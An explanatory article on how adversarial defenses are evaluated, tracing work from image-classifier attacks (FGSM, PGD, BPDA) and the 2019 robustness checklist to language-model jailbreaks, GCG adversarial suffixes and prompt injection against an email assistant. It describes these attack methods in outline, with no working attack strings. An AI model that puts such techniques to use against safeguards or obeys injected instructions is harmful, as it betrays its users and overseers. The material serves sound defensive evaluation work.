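# Checklists for Evaluating Adversarial Defenses, from Image Classifiers to Language Models

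## Background: attacks on classifiers and language models, and how defenses are tested

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a machine learning model get it wrong. The best-studied cases involve image classifiers, which assign labels such as "truck" or "panda" to pictures, but large language models have the same problem. A defense is any change to a model, or to the system around it, that is meant to make such attacks fail. Researchers test a defense by attacking it. If the attacks fail, the defense may be strong, or the attacks may have been weak. Researchers have repeatedly concluded that a defense was strong when they had only tested it with weak attacks.

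The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

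The direction of each tiny change came from the gradient. A classifier has a loss function, a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong, and the gradient of the loss shows, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise that number. The "fast gradient sign method" moves each pixel once, by a fixed amount ε, in the harmful direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

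Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. Goodfellow and his co-authors explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose part of a network multiplies n input values by weights of average magnitude m and adds the results. If every value changes by ε in the worst direction, the small shifts all add up and the sum moves by εmn. Because an image has many pixels, this total can be large even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

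### Worst-case robustness

A defense has to hold against the most damaging change an attacker is allowed to make, and the usual measure reflects this. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write the worst-case loss of a model f as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

For each image x, we take the highest loss among all altered images x′ within a distance ε of x, then average these maxima over the distribution of images. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. The distance D is often the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) or the Euclidean distance (ℓ2).

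A few hundred or a few thousand images are enough to estimate the average. The maximum is hard to find because nobody can try every altered image within the budget, and the loss rises and falls irregularly between them. Random trials help very little, since a million of them have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion cases. So evaluators run an attack, which is a search for a high loss, and report the highest loss it finds.

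Any error from that substitution makes the defense look stronger than it is, because a search can miss the maximum but never exceed it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats any measured risk as a lower bound on the true risk, and calls the gap between the two the model's "obscurity" to the attack. Likewise, the accuracy under attack reported in a defense paper is an upper bound on the true value. Ordinary machine learning tests do not have this problem, since a held-out test set gives an unbiased estimate of average error. Closing the gap requires a better attack rather than more test images.

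The error can also rank defenses in the wrong order. Uesato and colleagues compared two defenses under the same budget on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Under the original style of evaluation, PixelDefend, which "cleans" an image before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy, while an adversarially trained network kept 47%. Stronger attacks reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to below 10%, but the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only slightly below 47%.

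### Gradient attacks, and what to do when the gradient fails

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard strong attack on image classifiers. It takes the fast gradient sign step many times over, in small increments. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

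The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and takes a step of size α that raises the loss. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves the image back to the nearest allowed point if the step has carried it outside the allowed region S. The attacker repeats this until the loss stops rising, and may then start again from another random point in case the first run got stuck. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also used PGD for a defense called adversarial training, in which the developer runs PGD against the network during training and trains it to label the resulting images correctly.

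PGD searches for adversarial examples by following the gradient. Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a defense might round pixel values before classifying an image. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress, even though an adversarial example may be as close to the original image as before. Designers sometimes mask gradients on purpose, but often they do it by accident.

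Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, devised a way around such obstacles, backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which turns the input into an output, and a backward pass, which works out how the output depends on the input. With BPDA the attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass, and on the backward pass replaces the awkward component with a smooth function that behaves much like it. Suppose the component is a filter g that cleans the image. Its output resembles its input, so the replacement can simply be "do nothing":

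$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it still finds an adversarial example. The attack should use the replacement only on the backward pass. When the three researchers also used it on the forward pass, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another.

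If a defense resizes each image by a random amount, the gradient for one draw may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging over many draws. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to fool classifiers in the physical world, where angle, lighting and camera noise vary. They 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern optimized over simulated views, and a classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. Because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, an attacker facing a randomized defense can sample the randomness several times at each step, compute a gradient for each sample and follow the mean.

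### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and GCG

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives the model to make it comply anyway. In prompt injection, the user is honest, and the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in data that the model reads. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, give the example of a virtual assistant that reads and writes its user's email. A hostile message could hijack the assistant and extract the user's correspondence. They point out that a jailbreak need not be stealthy, whereas prompt injection may face stricter constraints on what counts as a valid attack. A filter that looks for dangerous content would likely miss an injected instruction to forward an email, because forwarding an email is harmless when the user asks for it.

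Both attacks differ from the panda case in ways that complicate testing. A jailbreaker can write any text the chat window accepts, so limiting the attack to tiny changes rarely makes sense. The output also has no correct label to compare it with, so the evaluator must choose a rule for what counts as success. Carlini and colleagues used a crude rule, counting an attack as successful if the output contained a chosen toxic word.

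Text is also harder to search, because a pixel can change by a small fraction but nothing lies halfway between two tokens (the words or pieces of words a language model reads). This difficulty can weaken attacks and make a defense look stronger than it is. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues ran two existing text attacks against Vicuna, an open chat model fine-tuned to avoid harmful output, and neither succeeded more than about 8% of the time. To check whether the attacks were too weak, they built test cases in which they knew from brute-force search that a successful input existed. The attacks failed to find those inputs as well. The low success rates on Vicuna were therefore not evidence of robustness, and the team conjectured that better text attacks would succeed.

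One appeared the following month. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, presented Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It leaves the user's request alone and appends a string of extra tokens, the suffix, which it then optimizes. The loss is the negative log probability that the model's reply opens with an agreed target phrase, an affirmative restatement of the request:

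$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\big(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}\big)$$

Here the first n tokens are the prompt, including the suffix, and the starred tokens are the target opening. This opening is a proxy for compliance, since a model that begins by agreeing will usually go on to comply. At each step, GCG uses gradients to list the replacement tokens that seem likely to lower the loss most at each position in the suffix. The gradient only roughly predicts the effect of swapping a whole token, so GCG draws a random batch of these single-token swaps, runs the model on each, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss.

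GCG needs white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's weights and code. On Vicuna it produced the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases, compared with 25 for an older method, AutoPrompt. The main difference is that AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance at each step, while GCG considers them all. The setup differed from Carlini and colleagues', so the 88% and the earlier 8% are not directly comparable, but the conjecture had plainly held up. Suffixes optimized on open models also worked on some closed ones, where the attacker had only black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Zou and colleagues report success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude.

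### The re-evaluations of 2017 and 2018

Work on image classifiers had gone through this cycle several times by then. An early case was defensive distillation, a training method that cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without the defense.

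Since classifying adversarial examples correctly was proving so difficult, other researchers tried to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Six were much less effective than believed even against a strong general attack that was not tailored to the detector. Against tailored attacks, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector, which inspected the inner layers of the network, had caught 99% of the images made by simple attacks. Against the stronger general attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images, and the tailored attack defeated it completely.

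The most instructive case is a detector based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. The detector ran each image through the network many times and flagged the image if the predictions varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first added this uncertainty score directly to their loss function, but the detector still caught 60% of the attacks because the score varied over such a wide range that gradient descent could not balance it against the other terms. They then replaced the score with the summed loss over many fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. This attack had to change the images more than the attacks on the other defenses did, and Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten defenses that was not completely broken. Still, an evaluator who had stopped after the first attempt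 could have truthfully reported that the detector caught 60% of attacks designed to defeat it.

Carlini and Wagner recommended that researchers use the strongest known attacks, show that an attacker who knows the defense also fails, report false positives along with true positives, release their code, and test on more than MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They had found a detector that worked on MNIST because the borders of the digit images are nearly always pure black and typical attacks disturbed them, so its success there was not evidence about adversarial examples in general. They conceded that much of their advice might seem obvious, but noted that most of the papers they had examined followed none of it.

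Combining detectors added little protection. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) distinguished a static adversary, who is unaware of any defense, from an adaptive one, who knows the defense and adjusts to it. Feature squeezing, which compares a model's answers on an image and on simplified copies of it, had reached 99.74% detection accuracy on digits against static attacks. The researchers' adaptive attacks beat each component of feature squeezing on every image they tried, and the combination was little stronger than its strongest component.

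The 2018 study that introduced BPDA, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined the nine papers accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. One of the nine described a way to characterize adversarial examples and was not intended as a defense. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the study's term for gradient masking that results from how a defense is built. Some of these gradients were missing or incorrect, some changed with random choices, and some vanished or exploded over a very long computation. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within each original paper's threat model (the attacker's stated goals, knowledge and capabilities). The other two papers used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

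Some of the original evaluations had come close to finding the flaw. The designers of a defense that randomly resizes and pads each image had considered an attack over a larger range of random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". EOT did this and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Another paper proposed thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, and combined it with adversarial training. It reported 80% accuracy under white-box attack, but only 67% on images made to fool a different model. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the white-box attack must have been too weak. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

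Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommended that a defense paper define a realistic threat model and make specific, testable claims, such as a stated accuracy within a stated budget against an attacker with full access. The paper should also test the defense against adaptive attacks, which they define as attacks built after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model.

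They acknowledged that most of this repeated earlier work. The last item was already familiar, since all nine papers had argued that their methods resisted adaptive, white-box attacks, but the attacks they tested were often badly designed. One team had tested a randomized network by taking a single gradient step, computed from a single draw of the randomness. An attack that took many steps and averaged ten draws at each one reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Researchers needed to know how to build an adaptive attack and how to recognize when it was failing because of its own flaws rather than the strength of the defense. In 2019, nine researchers, including Carlini, Athalye and Mądry, set out to write that guidance.

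## The 2019 guidance on evaluating robustness

The study of obfuscated gradients won a best paper award at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which gave the team a second talk. Nicholas Carlini spent all of it on how to test a defense, and he published a short version of the advice on his website as *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). He has since marked that page as out of date and sends readers to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the longer paper he wrote with eight others.

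Four of the nine authors worked at Google Brain (Carlini, Nicolas Papernot, Ian Goodfellow and Alexey Kurakin), three at MIT (Anish Athalye, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Mądry) and two at the University of Tübingen (Wieland Brendel and Jonas Rauber). They wrote for people who build defenses and for readers and reviewers who judge someone else's evaluation. The paper gives general principles, then a checklist of common mistakes, then the reasoning behind each item.

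Carlini and colleagues planned the guidance as a living document. Its source text is in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change, and newcomers could become authors. In the repository's introduction, Carlini and colleagues predicted that the fundamentals would last but that most of the specific advice might soon be out of date.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" changed little after the version of February 18, 2019. Its changelog has only two entries, one for the initial revision and one for a note on author order two days later (both are dated 2018, evidently by mistake). The paper also gained some material that the changelog doesn't mention, including advice on restarting an attack from many random points and an argument that limits on an attacker's computing power mean little unless a defense can prove how much computation an attack needs. The headed items of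 the checklist and the list of nine contributors stayed the same.

### Three reasons for studying robustness

Carlini and colleagues begin with the reasons for testing a model against an adversary. The obvious one is security, since someone may profit from getting malware past a detector, spam past a filter or an advertisement past an ad-blocker. They are less convinced by a popular example in the field, the altered road sign that fools a self-driving car, because few real attackers would make money from it.

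Another reason applies even if no attacker exists. Rare failures can happen by chance, and ordinary testing is likely to miss them. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials would almost certainly miss the failure, and an even chance of seeing it would take about 690 million trials. An adversary looks for the failure on purpose, so if a capable adversary cannot make the system misbehave, that is strong evidence that chance will not either.

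The remaining reason is scientific. By 2019 machines matched or beat people at Go, chess and some image classification tasks, yet an adversary could often reduce an image classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing. The researchers took this as a sign that people and machines make decisions in fundamentally different ways, so they treated robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy. They concede in a footnote that some adversarial examples also seem to fool people who see an image only briefly.

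The reason for a study affects how to run it. A test of a spam filter whose inner workings the attacker cannot see differs greatly from a worst-case test of a car's vision system. But all three reasons require estimating the greatest vulnerability, so the guidance advises evaluators to assume an attacker who will spend as long as it takes to find the best attack.

### The checklist

The checklist has 25 headed items in three tiers. "Severe flaws" can invalidate a paper's claims. "Common pitfalls" can hide a weak defense, but many apply only to certain kinds of defense. "Special cases" matter for even fewer evaluations or only add supporting evidence.

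| Tier | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|
| Severe flaws | Think about the evaluation instead of following the list mindlessly |
| Severe flaws | State a precise threat model |
| Severe flaws | Run adaptive attacks, concentrating on the strongest |
| Severe flaws | Release source code and trained models |
| Severe flaws | Report accuracy when nobody is attacking |
| Severe flaws | Run basic sanity tests on attack success rates |
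| Severe flaws | Plot attack success against perturbation budget |
| Severe flaws | Check that adaptive attacks do better than any others |
| Severe flaws | Describe the attacks, including all their settings |
| Common pitfalls | Use attacks that really differ from one another |
| Common pitfalls | Try an attack without gradients, and one that sees only the predicted label |
| Common pitfalls | Try adversarial examples made on a similar model |
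| Common pitfalls | Average over the random choices of a randomized defense |
| Common pitfalls | Work around components that have no usable gradient |
| Common pitfalls | Check that the attack has converged |
| Common pitfalls | Explore the attack's settings and report those chosen |
| Common pitfalls | Compare with prior work and explain differences |
| Common pitfalls | Test a general-purpose defense under broader threat models |
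| Special cases | Investigate whether a proof of robustness is possible |
| Special cases | Attack with random noise |
| Special cases | Aim for a particular wrong answer as well as for any wrong answer |
| Special cases | Remove parts of the defense and attack what is left |
| Special cases | Try any new attack on defenses known to be weak |
| Special cases | Try the defense on data other than images |
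| Special cases | Count an input as broken if any attack breaks it |

The guidance discusses language under its item on data other than images. The researchers considered audio the easiest next step because a recording, like a picture, consists of many nearly continuous values. They warned that defenses are often harder to carry over to text because it is discrete.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" calls the items on its checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defense could probably pass every item, and some of the strongest defenses of the time did not meet them all, including the adversarial training of Mądry, one of the nine researchers who wrote the paper. The paper warns readers against running an evaluation straight from the list or using it to decide whether someone else's evaluation is good enough.

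This seems to conflict with the top tier, where they write that an evaluation with an error on any item probably has "fundamental and irredeemable flaws", because it is hard to see how such an item can be optional. They answer that an evaluator may depart from an item but should be ready to justify doing so. A reviewer who finds an item missing then has a reason to ask about it, but not yet to reject the paper.

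How the items were chosen also explains the caution. "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" includes an item only if following it would have exposed the flaw in several known broken evaluations. The checklist is therefore a record of past mistakes, and the paper predicts that the common mistakes of the future will be different.

### Doubting one's own results

The evidence for a defense is that attacks on it failed, so the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the evaluator tried. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool", which they think applies especially here. A team that has built a defense and seen the standard attacks fail has good reason to believe in its work. They argue that the team must then switch entirely to trying to prove the defense ineffective.

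Carlini and colleagues report that attacks very often fail because the evaluator made a correctable error in applying them. Such an error makes the defense look better, so nobody has a reason to look for it, whereas a mistake in ordinary programming usually makes the numbers worse, so the programmer looks for it. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, including Carlini, later addressed how to debug failed attacks.

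The nine researchers wrote that independent teams should re-test results even if every defense paper followed all their advice, because they did not expect self-criticism to be enough. They put the ratio at about one re-evaluation paper for every ten papers proposing a defense.

### Releasing code and models

Independent re-testing is much easier when the original code is public. For their 2018 study of nine ICLR papers, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as evaluating their security. An eight-page conference paper rarely has room for every detail of a defense, so Carlini and colleagues regard the source code as the defense's definitive description.

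*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks researchers to release a defense's trained model as well as its source code, because some researchers lack the resources to train it again. The released model should be the one evaluated in the defense paper, or new results may not be comparable with the published ones. The guidance also asks for clear installation instructions and a one-line script that runs the complete defense on a single input. Developers tend to write code that processes thousands of images as fast as possible, but an outsider who wants to attack the defense needs to start with simple code that is certain to be correct.

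Researchers may have followed the advice to release code more fully than any other advice on the list. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences, and every team had either published its code or supplied it on request. Tramèr and colleagues read that code for hints about where each defense might fail.

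However, public code can contain errors, and an evaluator who runs a faulty version of a strong attack has in effect run a weak one. In 2025, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, found that many tests of attacks still relied on unverified implementations, mismatched models and unequal computing budgets.

### Proofs, and the true accuracy of earlier defenses

Carlini and colleagues prefer a proof of robustness to any number of failed attacks. An attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a proof gives a lower bound. Suppose the best known attack reduces a model to 47% accuracy on a set of images, and a proof guarantees that no attack within the budget can push it below 20%. The worst-case accuracy on those images then lies between 20% and 47%. A better attack can lower the upper bound, but the lower bound holds if the proof is correct.

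The 2019 guidance listed proofs of robustness among the special cases because few defenses at the time could use them. Most of the available techniques required a network designed for the proof, and checking an arbitrary network of even modest size often took too much computation. Researchers could certify a small amount of robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but the best unproven defenses often appeared to offer orders of magnitude more.

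A typical proof also shows only that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of any image in a particular test set. It does not establish this for images outside that set, which are mostly what a deployed classifier will see. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues do not equate these guarantees with proofs in cryptography.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" recommends comparing new defenses with the corrected results of earlier ones. If a paper claimed 99% accuracy under attack and a later attack reduced that to 80%, the comparison should use 80%, because "the original result is wrong". Against the old claim, a new defense that reaches 85% would look like a step backward when it is an improvement, provided that the 85% survives later attacks. The paper also warns against building on ideas that have already been broken, as many defenses had done. It recommends looking up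 the attacks that defeated similar defenses and trying those first, since existing attacks had beaten an "unfortunately large number" of defenses without modification.

### Uptake

Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) wrote the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* for people who design defenses. They based its principles for building and evaluating defenses on the 2019 guidance and on Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors.

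Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. These figures are rough. For 2017 and 2018, they cite the two earlier re-evaluations, which covered ten detectors and nine papers. The checklist cannot have caused all of the rise, because part of it came before February 2019, and Tramèr and colleagues credit community efforts and guidelines in general.

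Some teams went further and answered the checklist item by item. In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed a variant of adversarial training. They trained a second neural network to produce the altered images, instead of using PGD, and trained the classifier against it. They wrote in an appendix that their evaluation was trustworthy because they had verified "all items" on the 2019 list.

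They tried 100,000 random changes per image, attacked with adversarial examples made on other models, and showed that PGD always succeeds once the perturbation budget is large enough. Many of the papers whose defenses were broken in earlier years included no comparable tests.

But several of the written answers are thin. Under "State a precise threat model", Jiang and colleagues list things their defense does not contain, such as a detector or a denoiser, and never mention the attacker's goals, knowledge or capabilities. They do give a budget in the main text and say there that the attacker can see the model's parameters. The entry on clean accuracy reads, in full, "We reported." They omit the list's first item, which is not to follow it mindlessly, and the item on releasing code and models, though they promise in a first-page footnote to release code once a conference accepts the paper.

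Two of the answers fit poorly with the paper's own results. Under one item, the evaluator should verify that adaptive attacks do better than any others. The only attack built specially for this defense was the network that had helped to train it. Against the simpler of the two main versions of the defense, the attack network left the classifier with 49.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ordinary PGD with 100 steps left it with 47.72%. The attack network was also slightly weaker than PGD against the other version. Jiang and colleagues could fairly reply that PGD already suits their finished classifier because it is an ordinary network with nothing added, but then a reader learns very little from this comparison.

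Another item is whether the attack has converged, for which Jiang and colleagues point to a plot of accuracy against the number of steps. In their tables, accuracy was lower with 100 steps than with 20 in every case where they report both. The largest drop, from 75.33% to 67.84%, was in a rival method they used as a baseline. The tables stop at 100 steps, so they don't show where the decline ends. The comparison with Mądry's adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is also uneven, because they copied its accuracy under 20 steps, 47.04%, from the original paper and did not run the 100-step attack on it. Their simpler version beats that figure by four points under 20 steps, but by less than one point under 100. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, they ran both attacks on both methods, and their method kept its advantage.

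None of this shows that the defense is weak. It belongs to the family of methods that survived the 2018 re-evaluation. But a reader would have had to go back to the tables to judge how strong the evaluation was, because the completed checklist showed almost nothing about it.

### Passing the checks and failing anyway

The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied are a harder test of the checklist's value. Nearly all of the original papers had met its most important requirement by running adaptive attacks, and all thirteen teams shared their code. The leading machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted the papers. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses, reducing accuracy substantially below what each paper had claimed, and in most cases they found that the defense added no robustness.

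They picked the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so their result of thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate of how many published defenses fail. But they chose the defenses before knowing the results and reported every one. It is fair to conclude that an evaluation with adaptive attacks and open code could still be badly wrong, and that peer review did not reliably catch such errors.

Some checklist items describe a test with a clear failing result. For example, if an attack with no limit on its budget fails to reach 100% success, something is wrong with the attack. But a team can satisfy "Perform adaptive attacks" just by attempting one, and the checklist doesn't measure how good the attempt was. Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers commonly reused an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without asking how it should change for the new one. Those researchers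 could still honestly tick the box. The 2019 text warned against this in several paragraphs on why existing attacks may fail against a new defense, but the checklist entry is only one line long.

The evaluators also had the tools they needed. Tramèr and colleagues used no new techniques against any of the thirteen defenses, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They suspected that earlier attack papers were partly to blame for the weak evaluations, because those papers usually presented only the successful attack and left out how anyone had found it. So for each defense they described the whole process, from first reading the paper, through guessing at the defense's weak points, to finding the attack that worked.

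## Stating a threat model

To design a fair attack on a defense, an evaluator must know what the defense should withstand. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense because it states the conditions under which the defense should work and what the defense guarantees.

One reason to state a threat model applies even to researchers with no interest in security. A scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible experiment could contradict it. If a paper claims only that its classifier is "robust", the designers can dismiss any counterexample by replying that the change was too large or that a real attacker would know less, so no experiment could contradict the claim. If they mean that the classifier resists every attacker, the claim is false, because an attacker could swap the picture for a different one.

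### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

An attacker might want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. The designers of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Harmless programs that look malicious are a nuisance, but no attacker gains much from them.

A threat model must limit the attacker's capabilities, because an attacker with no limits could alter the network's stored weights or tamper with its input data, and no defense against adversarial examples could prevent that. For images, the usual limit is a perturbation budget, which caps how much the attacker can change the image. This assumes that a small enough change doesn't affect the true label. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat if every pixel shifts by one shade. The budget therefore also defines what counts as an error, which is any label other than the original image's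 true label for a change within the budget.

Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum, since a model that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer limits. In other fields, a budget makes little sense. For example, someone disguising malware can rewrite as much of the program as they like, as long as it still does its damage.

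An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box access. The attacker may have a limited number of queries, may see the model's probabilities or only its final answer, and may or may not have the training data. Under the guidance, designers should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, even when the weights are hidden. A defense that resists a less informed attacker may not resist a fully informed one. This assumption is Kerckhoffs' principle, named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military cryptography in 1883. Relying on a secret design instead is called "security through obscurity".

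According to the guidance, there is therefore no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 study of ten detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even against this attacker. They later regretted not making this purpose explicit and asked researchers to stop citing the study to justify that threat model.

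A threat model also limits which attacks count as breaking a defense. Suppose the designers claim robustness to changes of Euclidean length up to 1.5. A critic who fools the model by changing every pixel by up to 0.1 has not refuted that claim, because on a CIFAR-10 image those changes can add up to a length of about 5.5. Carlini and colleagues still consider such a result useful, since it shows that the defense may have limited practical value.

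This rule could lead designers to state a threat model so narrow that nobody can break the defense. The checklist partly addresses this with the guideline that a threat model justified by security should realistically describe some attacker. A critic can then object that the threat model is unrealistic without claiming that the defense fails.

### What a defense may keep secret

Kerckhoffs' principle allows some secrets. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and hide only the keys. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to justify anything they keep hidden by showing that it is easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker who can query the system cannot extract any information about it.

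If the defender draws new random numbers for each image, those numbers pass both tests. The attacker may know the distribution but cannot know the next draw. A single random vector that the defender always adds to the network's output fails the second test, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The design of a defense is also a poor secret, because the defender has to invent a new defense if it leaks.

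### What changes for language models

Much of this advice assumes a model with one well-defined task. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, an ICML paper, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. Two of the four researchers, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had worked on the 2020 study of thirteen defenses.

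Threat models for image classifiers use a perturbation budget to limit how much an attacker can change a picture, so that a picture of a cat still shows a cat after the attack. Jailbreaks of language models have no equivalent limit, because instructions for making a weapon are harmful whatever the user typed to get them. Attackers have used role-play, strings of gibberish and very long inputs, and there is no common measure for comparing the size of these changes. Still, some inputs clearly shouldn't count, such as a request to repeat a harmful text that the user supplied. The output is harmful, but the attack has revealed no new weakness.

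Harm has no formal definition. Researchers first searched outputs for fixed phrases and now mostly ask a judge, usually another language model, which makes the definition circular. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts also struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

Attackers who have a model's weights may also fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples. Studying this threat would be pointless for an image classifier, since the attacker could just train it to be wrong. The threat matters for language models because someone who wants dangerous information from one does not mind damaging its other abilities. Defenses meant to survive fine-tuning are even harder to evaluate, because the attacker searches over the model's parameters, which often have a thousand times as many dimensions as the input, and the attack has more settings that an evaluator can get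 wrong.

The missing definition of harm is a more serious problem for falsifiability than the missing budget. A claim that no input will produce a certain output is easy to test in principle, even without a budget, because one counterexample refutes it. Without a budget, researchers mainly lose a way to compare partial successes. Without a definition of harm, the two sides can disagree about whether a given output is a counterexample at all. This is less of a problem for prompt injection because, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge, the attacker often has a concrete goal, such as making an assistant send an unauthorized email, and researchers can check in a test environment whether it happened.

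Rando and colleagues also discuss several opposing views. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally moved from simplified problems, such as those with pixel budgets, to the real ones. Researchers could have invented similar toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks confined to a prefix of fixed length, but mostly chose to study unrestricted attackers.

They separate two reasons for doing the research. If a paper is about real-world security, a vague problem is acceptable when the harm is clear and immediate. Showing that people can manipulate a deployed model is worthwhile even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. If a paper is meant to advance scientific understanding, they recommend a narrow problem with a formal definition. They want each paper to state its reason and readers to judge it accordingly. They add that a field unable to solve narrow,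 formal problems has little hope of solving broad, vague ones.

That last step is open to question, because a practical problem sometimes has a solution that the formal one lacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve language model defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but left out systems in which an agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text. In most of their test cases, an attack on such a system was bound to fail. However, these systems can do fewer tasks.

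Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard to define what a language model must never say, because a user can split a harmful request into harmless questions. They are replying to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, since a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, while a classifier must output "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole but never for pictures of cats.

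Others think it is enough to make failures rare by combining safeguards and keeping some of them secret. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but object that it stops outsiders from testing the system properly. Some also argue that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be true of typical attacks, but that the worst case has barely improved.

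The paper's argument is stronger on measurement than on progress. If researchers cannot evaluate defenses reliably, they cannot tell how much progress the field is making. That conclusion is weaker than the one in the title.

### A worked example

The claim "our method resists prompt injection", made about an assistant that reads and answers email, is too vague to refute. The table gives a testable version, with illustrative numbers.

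| Part | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Goal | The assistant sends a message to an address that the user neither supplied nor approved. The log of sent mail decides. |
| Access | The attacker knows the code, weights and prompts, including those of the defense, but not a key that the defender draws afresh for each email. |
| Controlled text | The attacker writes the body of one incoming email, up to 2,000 tokens, and nothing else. |
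| Query budget | The attacker may try 1,000 emails per task and sees what the assistant does each time. |
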